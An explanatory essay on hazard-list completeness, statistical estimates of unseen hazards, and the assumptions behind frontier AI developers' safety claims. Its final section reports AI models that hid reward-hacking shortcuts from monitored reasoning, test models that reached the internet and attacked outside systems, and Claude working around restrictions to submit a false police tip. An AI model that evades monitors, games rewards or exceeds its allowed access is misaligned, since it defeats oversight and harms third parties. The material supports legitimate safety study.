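None of these comparisons can reveal a hazard that everybody missed, because it does not appear on the combined list. Accident records provide a harder test. Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, used both kinds of comparison to evaluate HAZOP, a method in which a team looks for ways a system could deviate from its design. According to Caseley and colleagues' summary, HAZOP found 89 per cent of the relevant hazards found by any method in the experiment, but only 71 per cent of those in accident reports. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributed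 the omissions partly to the search procedures, which resemble rules of thumb more than an algorithm.

For a later study, *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They judged that four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified 55 per cent of the contributing factors in a plant-wide analysis. The figure was 66 per cent for physical factors, 49 per cent for human factors and 33 per cent for factors in management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnoses of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

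These percentages could be too high, because people who know how an accident happened tend to overrate how easily an analyst would have foreseen it. They could also be too low if the plants had already dealt with their more obvious hazards, since the remaining incidents would be unusually hard to predict. The results are old and come from process plants, but the weak spots are relevant to the warehouse. For example, the people-detector misdiagnoses the state of the process when it reports that an occupied lane is empty.

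More optimistically, the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports that when two equally expert teams applied HAZOP to the same unit, 80 per cent of their findings overlapped, and each team missed 5 per cent of the major scenarios that the other found. This again compares teams with each other, so it leaves out whatever both missed.

Aviation has had decades to improve its hazard lists. Bloomfield and Rushby state that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures that have occurred to requirements validation, the process of ensuring that the requirements cover every hazard, and note that the fault may lie earlier, in the hazard analysis. Their main example is the 737 MAX, where nobody dealt adequately with the failure of a single sensor.

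### Counter-arguments and language models

Another way to find omissions is to challenge the safety case with defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its claims. For example, the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind has the defeater "unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up". In the warehouse, the claim that a vehicle will brake for anybody in its lane has the defeater "unless something reflective stands between them". A critic could write that defeater knowing only that the vehicle relies on a camera.

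In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that teams often document defeaters poorly. They drew up 16 criteria for a good record from a review of 46 papers, and designed a card that lists who raised the defeater, how they found it, where it applies, what the team did about it, what risk remains and what conditions should prompt another review. They tried the cards on two case studies and left user testing for future work.

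Gohar and colleagues also cite work in which language models generate defeaters and people review them. Language models suit this task because they can quickly list hundreds of reasons why an occupied lane might look empty, and mirrors could well be among them. They can do the same for every row of an STPA table, which would exhaust a team of engineers.

Getting more suggestions from a model does not make a list of hazards complete. Ten runs of the same model are less independent than ten separate teams, because every run draws on the same training, so they may all miss the same hazards. Someone also has to judge each suggestion, and a reviewer with 500 of them may dismiss an important one.

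Suokas and Pyy's design would be a good way to test a model. Researchers could describe a system as it was before an incident and count how many of the contributing factors the model lists. The incidents would have to be more recent than the model's training data, because the model might otherwise reproduce the accident report. Defeater cards would help with a slower test. They record whether a person or a program found each defeater, so after a few years a company could compare how many of its near misses each had anticipated.

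### Unknown hazards in nuclear power and spaceflight

Nuclear regulators call this problem completeness uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes it from uncertainty about the numbers in a risk assessment, such as how often a pump fails, and from uncertainty about which model to use. It also treats known and unknown omissions differently.

A known omission might be a type of event that the analysts left out to save time. They can add it, or use deliberately pessimistic figures to show that it contributes little to the risk. Neither remedy is possible for a failure mode that nobody knows about, and the NRC accepts that no analysis can deal with it, whether or not the analysis uses probabilities. It relies instead on three general protections:

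- **Defence in depth** means having several barriers, so that harm requires more than one of them to fail. In the warehouse, a soft bumper gives some protection when the camera and its software have both let a person down.
- **Safety margins** leave room for error. Halving a vehicle's speed reduces the energy of an impact to a quarter, whether the cause is a mirror or a worn brake.
- **Performance monitoring** means checking during operation that the plant behaves as the analysis predicted.

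The NRC therefore accepts that nobody can prove a list of hazards complete, and it still licenses reactors. It also relies less on monitoring than the approach criticized in the argument against completeness, because monitoring is only one of its three protections and the other two work without detecting anything.

Early in the space shuttle programme, the risk assessment had identified only a small fraction of the risk that eventually came to light, according to *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018). Everett and Dezfuli say the missing scenarios typically involve organisational problems or complex interactions between parts, as in the losses of Challenger and Columbia. They point out that an ordinary risk assessment gives the probability of failure from known causes, although people usually read it as the probability of failure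 from any cause. They propose adding an explicit allowance for unknown causes, which requires an estimate of how much is missing.

The shuttle was a new kind of vehicle that flew rarely, so the problem may be smaller for a mature design than the shuttle's record suggests. A learned system is more like the shuttle than a mature design, particularly if its makers retrain it often or sell it for new uses.

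### Safety as continual redesign

Dietterich holds that safety in an open world cannot be proved. A proof would require the system to recognise every situation its designers left out, and no method can guarantee that. Engineers can still prove narrower claims, such as that a vehicle will stop in time if the floor is dry and the detector reports the person at four metres. Dietterich has suggested calling such results provable safety "modulo assumptions", and measuring progress by how far engineers can reduce the assumptions.

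Following Leveson, Dietterich treats safety as something that people must keep restoring, much as a thermostat keeps restoring a room's temperature. New objects and conditions can disturb it, and so can budget cuts and staff reductions, which gradually push a system towards the edge of what is safe. The people who restore it include operators, the team that updates the system and government regulators. Dietterich wants them to count anomalies and near misses, because these can reveal a new failure mode before it hurts anybody.

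Dietterich also warns that making a system efficient can leave it vulnerable. Designers who reduce cost and weight as far as the known hazards allow leave little margin for unknown ones. Suppose the warehouse team shows that its vehicles can stop in time for every listed hazard. If it then raises the speed limit until they can only just stop in time, it uses up the margin that might have saved the worker with the mirror.

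The remedy is to stay "poised to adapt", a phrase Dietterich takes from the safety researcher David Woods. Design is never finished, so a company should be able to resume it whenever something new turns up. For the warehouse, that means keeping the simulator, the training photographs, the reasons for past decisions and people who know how to use them. After a near miss with a mirror, the team could add mirrors to the hazard list, take new photographs and require workers to cover reflective loads. Dietterich suggests that an AI system might safely make some repairs itself, such as marking a new hazardous area for its route planner to avoid.

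Redesign can introduce new hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who add a fire-suppression system to an electronics bay must then consider the hazards that arise if that system fails. In the warehouse, retraining the people-detector on mirrors could make it worse at something else.

Continual redesign also requires that people survive the first warning of a hazard. Warehouse vehicles are slow and near misses are common, so the team can expect to learn about many hazards before one kills somebody. Where the first occurrence could be a catastrophe, as in a nuclear plant, operators need safety margins and independent barriers before they know which hazards they will face.

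## Estimating how many hazards are still missing

A team can't prove that its hazard list is complete, but it can try to estimate how much is missing. Everett and Dezfuli's proposed allowance for unknown causes requires such an estimate, and two statistical methods can supply one. The Good–Turing method uses a log of past incidents to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. Capture–recapture uses the results of two separate searches to estimate how many hazards both missed. Extreme-value forecasts extend the trend of a kind of failure that testers already know, so they don't estimate how many hazards are missing.

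### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose the warehouse logs 40 incidents in a year, nearly all of them near misses, and the team sorts them by cause into 14 kinds. Three common kinds account for 25 incidents, four kinds occurred twice each, and seven kinds occurred once. The estimated chance that the next incident is of a new kind is the number of kinds that occurred once, f₁, divided by the number of incidents, n:

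f₁/n = 7/40 = 17.5 per cent

To see why, suppose each incident in turn had been the last of the 40 to arrive. It would have been of a new kind only if no other incident in the log is of the same kind, which is true of seven of them. If incidents arrive independently and the mix of kinds doesn't change, each of the 40 was equally likely to come last. Seven in 40 is therefore a fair estimate of how often the latest incident is of a new kind.

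Alan Turing devised the estimate while working to break the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why the estimate works, but Good forgot the details and had to justify it another way.

With only 40 incidents, the figure is very uncertain. One of the approximate 95 per cent intervals that Chang and colleagues compare also uses f₂, the number of kinds that occurred twice:

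(f₁ ± 1.96 × √(f₁ + 2f₂)) / n = (7 ± 1.96 × √15) / 40

This gives a range from zero to 36 per cent. A second formula, based on the Poisson distribution, gives 7 to 36 per cent. If every kind had occurred more than once, the estimate would be zero, but the second formula would still give an upper limit of 9 per cent. A bound by McAllester and Ortiz, quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), offers a stricter guarantee that holds for any mix of kinds, but for 40 incidents it is too loose to be useful, allowing an error of 83 percentage points either way. Reducing that to five points would take over 10,000 incidents.

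### Undiscovered paths in software testing

Automated software testing easily produces that much data. A fuzzer, for example, feeds millions of random inputs to a program to try to make it crash. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran a fuzzer for a week on a library that reads image files, and treated each path through the library's code as a kind.

After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were only 95 such paths, and the chance had fallen to about eight in ten million. No input had crashed the library. Since any crash would have counted as a new path, these figures are also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. The limits apply only to the kind of inputs this fuzzer tends to generate,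 and an attacker would choose inputs differently.

Böhme also estimated the total number of paths with a formula from ecology, where S is the number of kinds found so far:

estimated total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

After 12 hours, this gave an estimate of about 6,400 paths. After a week, the estimate was 5,408 and the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the early estimate was probably too high. For the warehouse, the formula gives 14 + 6 = 20 kinds of incident, with six still unseen.

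Later work found systematic errors in Good–Turing estimates. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that many fuzzers use earlier results to choose new inputs, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the test. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) introduced an estimator whose median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who stopped once the Good–Turing estimate fell below a threshold would waste seven times as much time as one who used the newer estimator. Good–Turing therefore seems to overestimate the remaining risk in fuzzing, but nobody has shown that it does so for warehouse incidents.

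### Sorting, harm and changing conditions

The estimate depends on how the team sorts its incidents. Suppose three of the seven single incidents involved a dropped glove, a loose strap and a scrap of plastic film. If the team files all three under "litter on the floor", f₁ falls to four and the estimate to 10 per cent. If it splits by aisle each of the four kinds that occurred twice, f₁ rises to 15 and the estimate to 37.5 per cent. The team should set its sorting rules before it counts, and group incidents by the remedy they need.

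Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same effect in data from body-worn motion sensors. They estimated the share of use in situations with too few examples. Sorting by activity gave 14 situations, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share rose as the sorting became finer. When they sorted another set of sensor data very finely, about 95 per cent of use fell in situations with fewer than five examples. They estimated each situation's probability from the examples themselves, so a situation with no examples had a probability of zero. The 95 per cent therefore counts only situations with one to four examples and leaves out any that nobody has recorded.

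Good–Turing also weighs kinds of incident by frequency, not harm, so the glove counts as much as the worker hidden behind a mirror. Pal and colleagues suggest multiplying each situation's probability by a weight for its consequences. In their illustration, falling forwards has a weight of 1 and walking a weight of 0.2. This works for rare situations that are already known, but nobody can assign a weight to a kind of incident that nobody has imagined.

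The assumption that the mix of incidents stays the same causes another problem. If the team eliminates the three common kinds, it should expect about 15 incidents next year instead of 40, and about seven of them will still be of new kinds. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind therefore rises to nearly half, even though the warehouse is safer. Reporting a rate avoids this confusion, because the fleet meets about seven new kinds of incident per 200,000 vehicle-hours both before and after the repairs.

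Even the rate holds only while the vehicles and the building stay the same. Koopman warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience.

Incidents may also not be independent, because all copies of a program have the same defects, as *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) notes. If a faulty update makes all fifty vehicles brake once for the same harmless shadow, the log grows to 90 incidents and the estimate drops to 8 per cent. The team has learned nothing about the kinds of incident it hasn't seen, so it should enter those fifty events as one.

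### Capture–recapture

Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two teams search the warehouse for hazards without conferring. The first finds 30 and the second finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team has found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 per cent. If it is just as good at finding hazards that the first team missed, then its own 24 are 60 per cent of all the hazards there are:

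total = 24/0.6 = 40, or in general n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of hazards on both. The teams have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 of the estimated 40 hazards, so four are missing. Multiplying the teams' miss rates gives the same answer. The first team misses 25 per cent of the hazards and the second misses 40 per cent, so 0.25 × 0.4 = 10 per cent of the 40 are on neither list. A standard 95 per cent interval for the total has an upper limit of about 45, which would mean nine missing.

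The weak step is the assumption that the second team is as likely to find a hazard the first team missed as one the first team found. Engineers with the same training tend to find and miss the same hazards. The table below varies only the overlap between the two teams' findings. There are always 40 hazards, of which the first team finds 30 and the second finds 24.

| How the teams work | On both lists | Known | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Really missing |
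|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 18 | 36 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| With the same blind spots | 22 | 32 | 32.7 | 0.7 | 8 |
| By dividing up the building | 14 | 40 | 51.4 | 11.4 | 0 |

When the teams share blind spots, the number of missing hazards doubles but the estimate falls below one, so the teams would conclude that they had finished. Hazards that neither team could ever find are worse still, because adding another ten would increase the number actually missing, shown in the last column, without changing the estimate.

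The same formula gives estimates for the two UK Ministry of Defence contractors whom Caseley and colleagues compared. At the midpoint, the estimate is 67.5 hazards, about 11 more than the contractors had found between them. At the end, it is 46.9, and they had found 46. But the contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard, so the second estimate could easily be too low.

### Tests of capture–recapture

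Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document or program. Eick and colleagues, who pioneered this use, applied it to 13 review sessions, but nobody knew the true number of defects, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam concluded that the estimates come out too low because software development does not fully meet the method's assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience.

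*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were far too low. The warehouse could get more lists from its two teams by asking each engineer to write one separately before the team meets. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a method for crowdsourced testing that uses more lists. In a worked example, six batches of reports contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared in only one batch, and the method predicted 24 bugs in all.

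Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, estimated how many of a computer system's actions were missing from several incomplete logs, and checked the estimates against a separate ledger that kept the true count. When the logs lost records through real breakdowns, the 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro set aside another 23 runs, and if those count as failures, the result is 269 of 300.

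In a simulation, Theodoro then introduced a shared blind spot. Actions that one log could not record became a fifth more likely to be missing from the others. The interval now contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so a user could not have spotted the problem from the result. The warehouse team has to judge whether its searches were independent by looking at how it organised them, for example whether it chose people from different professions.

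Matching the lists is another source of error. When Theodoro matched records by description instead of by an exact identifier, the interval's success rate in one setting fell from 95 to 40 per cent. Hazards have no identifiers, so somebody must decide whether "vehicle fails to see worker" and "glare from the loading door" are the same hazard. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for security flaws found by fuzzers because it is unclear when two crashes have the same cause and because the samples are not independent.

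### Surprises in self-driving

Koopman applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a surprise is something missing from the requirements or the description of the operating conditions. An ordinary bug, where engineers knew what the car should do and got it wrong, does not count, so someone has to investigate each incident before adding it to the total. The idea comes from software reliability growth modelling, in which engineers use the falling number of bugs found each week to decide when a program is ready for release.

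The rate of surprises does not measure how many kinds of surprise there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and are both tested for a billion miles. The last row of the table adds the Good–Turing estimate, assuming nobody changes the software during the test.

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
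| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in the test | All, about ten times each | About 1 per cent |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | No surprises left | 1.01 million |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | Near zero | 99 per cent |

Both cars have about 1,000 surprises during the test, so counting surprises cannot distinguish them. The Good–Turing estimate differs between the cars because nearly all of the second car's surprises are of kinds that occurred only once. A developer should therefore record the kind of each surprise as well as the total number.

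Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe a less extreme case. A developer collects 100 million miles of road data, and some kinds of event each happen on average once every 100 million miles. By the Poisson formula, 37 per cent of those kinds will not appear in the data. If there are 1,000 such kinds, an event of one of the unseen kinds will occur about once every 270,000 miles.

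A known kind of hazard can also be hard to fix. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He expects that companies will not be able to train for enough rare events in the foreseeable future, and that robotaxis will still need remote assistants to handle the rest.

### Near misses and anomalies as early evidence

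All these estimates need data, and accidents are too rare to supply much. Near misses and anomalies (inputs or behaviour that look unusual) are more common. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), Dietterich wants organisations to count both. The paper takes these measures from a 1999 study by Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with few accidents. Such organisations habitually treat a small failure as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system.

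Suppose a vehicle in the warehouse stops half a metre from a worker with a mirror, and nobody is injured. An investigator would ask why it stopped so late, even though a manager could reasonably call the stop a success. Recording the near miss adds a kind of event that has occurred once to the log, which raises the Good–Turing estimate. Koopman and Wagner argue that where near misses are much more common than accidents, correcting the causes of near misses can increase confidence faster than accidents accumulate.

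Near misses are logged only if somebody notices and reports them, so a rise in their count may mean more danger or better reporting. A program can count anomalies automatically, but it may miss the failures that *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* describes, in which the system's behaviour has changed while its data still look normal. Many anomalies are also harmless, so their number is of little use until somebody has examined a sample and sorted it into kinds.

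### What a falling rate of surprises justifies

Suppose the warehouse team records six surprises in the first quarter of a year, then four, two and one in the next three quarters. If the true rate had stayed constant, a drop this large from the first half-year to the second would have had only about a 5 per cent chance, so the team has fair evidence that its repairs are working.

It can also expect surprises to remain fairly rare in the near future, as long as the vehicles and the building don't change. There was one surprise in the last quarter's 50,000 vehicle-hours, which gives an estimate of four a year, but the 95 per cent upper limit is 19 a year.

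A falling rate of surprises can level off. A car with both sets of surprises from Koopman's example, the 100 fairly common kinds and the 100,000 very rare ones, would start with two surprises per million miles. As engineers fixed the common kinds, the rate would drop to about one per million miles and stay there however long they continued. A team that extrapolated the early improvement would expect a safe car within a few years but never get one. Koopman calls this the heavy-tail ceiling, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that it could defeat any developer who relies on driving, failing and fixing.

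The rate also doesn't measure how severe the remaining surprises are, and a low rate per mile can still mean many surprises. At the same rate, a company that runs ten times as many vehicles will meet ten times as many surprises a week, and more if it expands into unfamiliar places.

Finally, surprises may seem rarer because people have stopped looking for them. The warehouse can test this by staging ten harmless incidents without warning, such as leaving an empty box in a lane, and counting how many staff report. If staff reported nine of the ten in January but only four of ten in December, the log would show fewer than half as many surprises even if just as many occurred.

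## Assumptions behind the safety claims of frontier AI developers

The warehouse's log of surprises can shrink because staff have stopped reporting them. A language model writes much of the evidence that goes into its developer's log, so if training teaches the model not to mention some kind of misbehaviour, the developer will count less of that misbehaviour even if it happens as often as before.

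Recording and monitoring assumptions matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. When such a company judges that its models pose an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, it relies on assumptions about what the models can do, what they tend to do, and whether its monitoring would detect a problem.

### What the safety frameworks promise

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they published their reasoning, the passages they relied on and a suggested improvement.

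Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

Under the benchmark, if a measure of risk reaches one threshold, a measure of the protections must reach another, or the company pauses. For example, a company might promise that once a model can guide a novice through most steps of making a pathogen, its filters will stop 99 per cent of requests for such help. The claim about protections works like a safety performance indicator, because an outsider could find it false.

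Few safety commitments were definite. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on unmeasurable words such as "severe". Phrases such as "may consider" left major decisions, including whether to pause development, to the company's discretion. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, so their limits could loosen whenever the industry's did.

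Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for risks outside familiar categories such as biological weapons and hacking. The frameworks also often did not make anyone responsible for the risk. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, although Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These scores measure what companies promise in public, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The scoring involved judgement, and Siméon Campos co-wrote both the assessment and the risk management framework behind its criteria, so a company might lose marks just for organising its safety work differently. Vague wording is a defect under any benchmark, however. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but wording such as "as appropriate" makes it hard to say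 what would count as a violation.

### The duty to say when a judgement stops holding

The European Union asks for something closer to an assumption record in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and Google have signed it. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups for its chapter on safety and security.

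Before releasing a model that could pose large-scale risks, a signatory must send a model report to the EU's AI Office. The report must include:

- a description of the model, its training, its expected uses and how the developer intends it to behave
- a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, including the safety margins
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
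- the results of the risk analysis, including assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems
- a description of the protections, and any reports from independent evaluators

The third item is the most important duty here. A developer has grounds to update the report if one of the listed conditions occurs, the model gains new abilities, a near miss suggests that the analysis was wrong, or the tests turn out to be less valid than they seemed. A developer must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

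Suppose a developer judges a model safe partly because it cannot work unaided for more than a day. The developer's report should then list longer unaided work as a condition that would undermine the judgement. If customers later connect the model to a tool that lets it work unaided for a week, the developer has to reassess the risk and cannot easily argue that the original judgement never depended on the limit.

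The Code also requires each signatory to estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built, and to state the assumptions behind the estimate. If the model arrives a year early, the developer can check which assumption failed.

However, the Code does not require a separate detector, threshold and owner for each condition. It requires monitoring after release and asks companies to allocate responsibility for risk, but a developer could still have no quick way to notice most of the conditions it lists. The duty to list conditions also covers only those that are reasonably foreseeable. Because the full report goes to the AI Office, outside researchers may never see the list.

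### Claims that can be examined one by one

Anthropic began writing this kind of argument before it had to. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, and set conditions for extending that judgement to later models. According to the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team chose nine representative pathways to catastrophe and tried to rule out each one. These included a model tampering with the results of safety experiments and a model stealing its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

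Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report also lists limitations, three of which correspond closely to particular claims. The last column of the table suggests evidence that would count against each claim.

| Anthropic's claim | Limitation that Anthropic lists | Evidence against the claim |
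|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | These capabilities may be stronger than the company believes | In a staged trial, a model completes a forbidden side task and the monitors miss it |
| Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes | A model behaves worse in real use than in matching tests |
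| Expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Some forms may be more harmful and harder to find than expected | A near miss occurs in a context that no test covered |

Another of the eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient. This assumes that the list of threat pathways is complete, which no test can confirm. An incident that follows a pathway missing from the list would refute the assumption.

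Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise gives about three pages to the "key assumptions" behind its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Anthropic's report is structured, but its wording is still open to this objection. "Very unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in 10,000, so a reader cannot tell how much contrary evidence should change the verdict. Cotra also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Stating a precise number would not provide such a method.

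### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of misbehaviour. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), a monitor that read the reasoning caught cheating on programming tasks far better than one that saw only actions and results. Penalising the models in training whenever the monitor flagged cheating helped at first, but under heavier training they kept cheating and hid their intentions from the written reasoning.

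*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called the ability to monitor reasoning a fragile opportunity. Its many authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among them Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind. The main assumption, that reasoning can be monitored, was already on record when Dragan and Popa (2026) described a case in which it had failed, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

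During training, a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards good results. Google penalised shortcuts, meaning solutions that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. The penalty was supposed to depend only on the solution, and Google assumed that it did. But it was also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning in one small training run, which was not part of any production model.

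*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's report. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

A simple calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the features of the solutions, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted words would have reported a 61 per cent improvement, although the total number of shortcuts had grown by about a quarter.

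Google could see the change because it also examined the solutions, a check that did not depend on the reasoning. It then compared the run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a production model.

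The measurements came from a later analysis of an existing run, so they were too late to protect it. The assumption that the grader never sees the reasoning could be checked much faster, because it is an impossibility assumption, like the one about vehicles driving in the dark. An engineer could plant a nonsense word in the reasoning and have a program stop the training if the word ever reached the grader. The check would take seconds, and nobody would have to judge what a shortcut looks like.

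Engineers removed the grader's access to the model's reasoning. Google now cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's, and warns that future models could inherit obscured reasoning if developers train them on text from the affected models. It adds that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on readable reasoning, so the accidents only slightly weakened the report's argument. But the accidents could still have hidden misbehaviour that somebody would otherwise have noticed.

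A model might also be able to control what its reasoning reveals even if there was no accident in training. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at this, but that nobody knew when it came out because the test for this ability did not yet exist. An assumption record from that time could only have listed the ability as unknown.

### Unintended actions on real websites

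In 2026, several Claude models that Anthropic was testing reached the open internet. Their instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, another attacked outside systems, and a third attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

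The instructions to the model included the assumption that the test had no internet access, but did not enforce it, and any checks that existed did not stop the runs. A program that tried to contact an outside address before each test, and cancelled the test if it connected, would have checked the assumption directly.

Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet. All four cases came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they had a common cause, as the stalled cars did in the San Francisco blackout. This makes the rate per transcript, which is below one in 100 million, nearly meaningless. A useful rate would instead divide by the number of separately built test environments, which is far smaller.

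Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the response. A program now monitors for models that unexpectedly gain internet access or try to escape a test environment. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked recent internal evaluations and found further configuration errors that models had made use of, but none that led to outside systems being compromised.

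The second problem involved a different assumption, that a model with access to real websites would stop when it met a restriction. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction.

In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

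Anthropic's August risk report describes two kinds of protection against unwanted actions inside the company. Some, such as sandboxes (sealed environments for tests and training), block an action, and others review transcripts afterwards. A review two months later is too slow for a false tip, which could mislead a detective on the day it arrives. The tip in this case was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Anthropic could not have counted on that when it planned the test.

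The two months also cover both detection and reporting, and delays in each need different remedies. The company needs a better detector if it took seven weeks to find the tip, but a response agreed in advance if it found the tip in a week and spent seven deciding what to do. A useful incident log would therefore record when the action happened, when somebody noticed it, and when the company told the people affected. Keeping records before anything goes wrong also helps because, according to the EU Code, the relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of a serious incident.

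Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This shaping action is hard to fault, because a model without a connection cannot send a false tip. But it does not make true the assumption that models stop at restrictions, and customers will continue to give models access to real websites.

### METR's review and Anthropic's position

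METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

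That last doubt affects how much a clean result is worth. Suppose that before any testing there is a probability p that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and that the tests would reveal such a flaw with probability c and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

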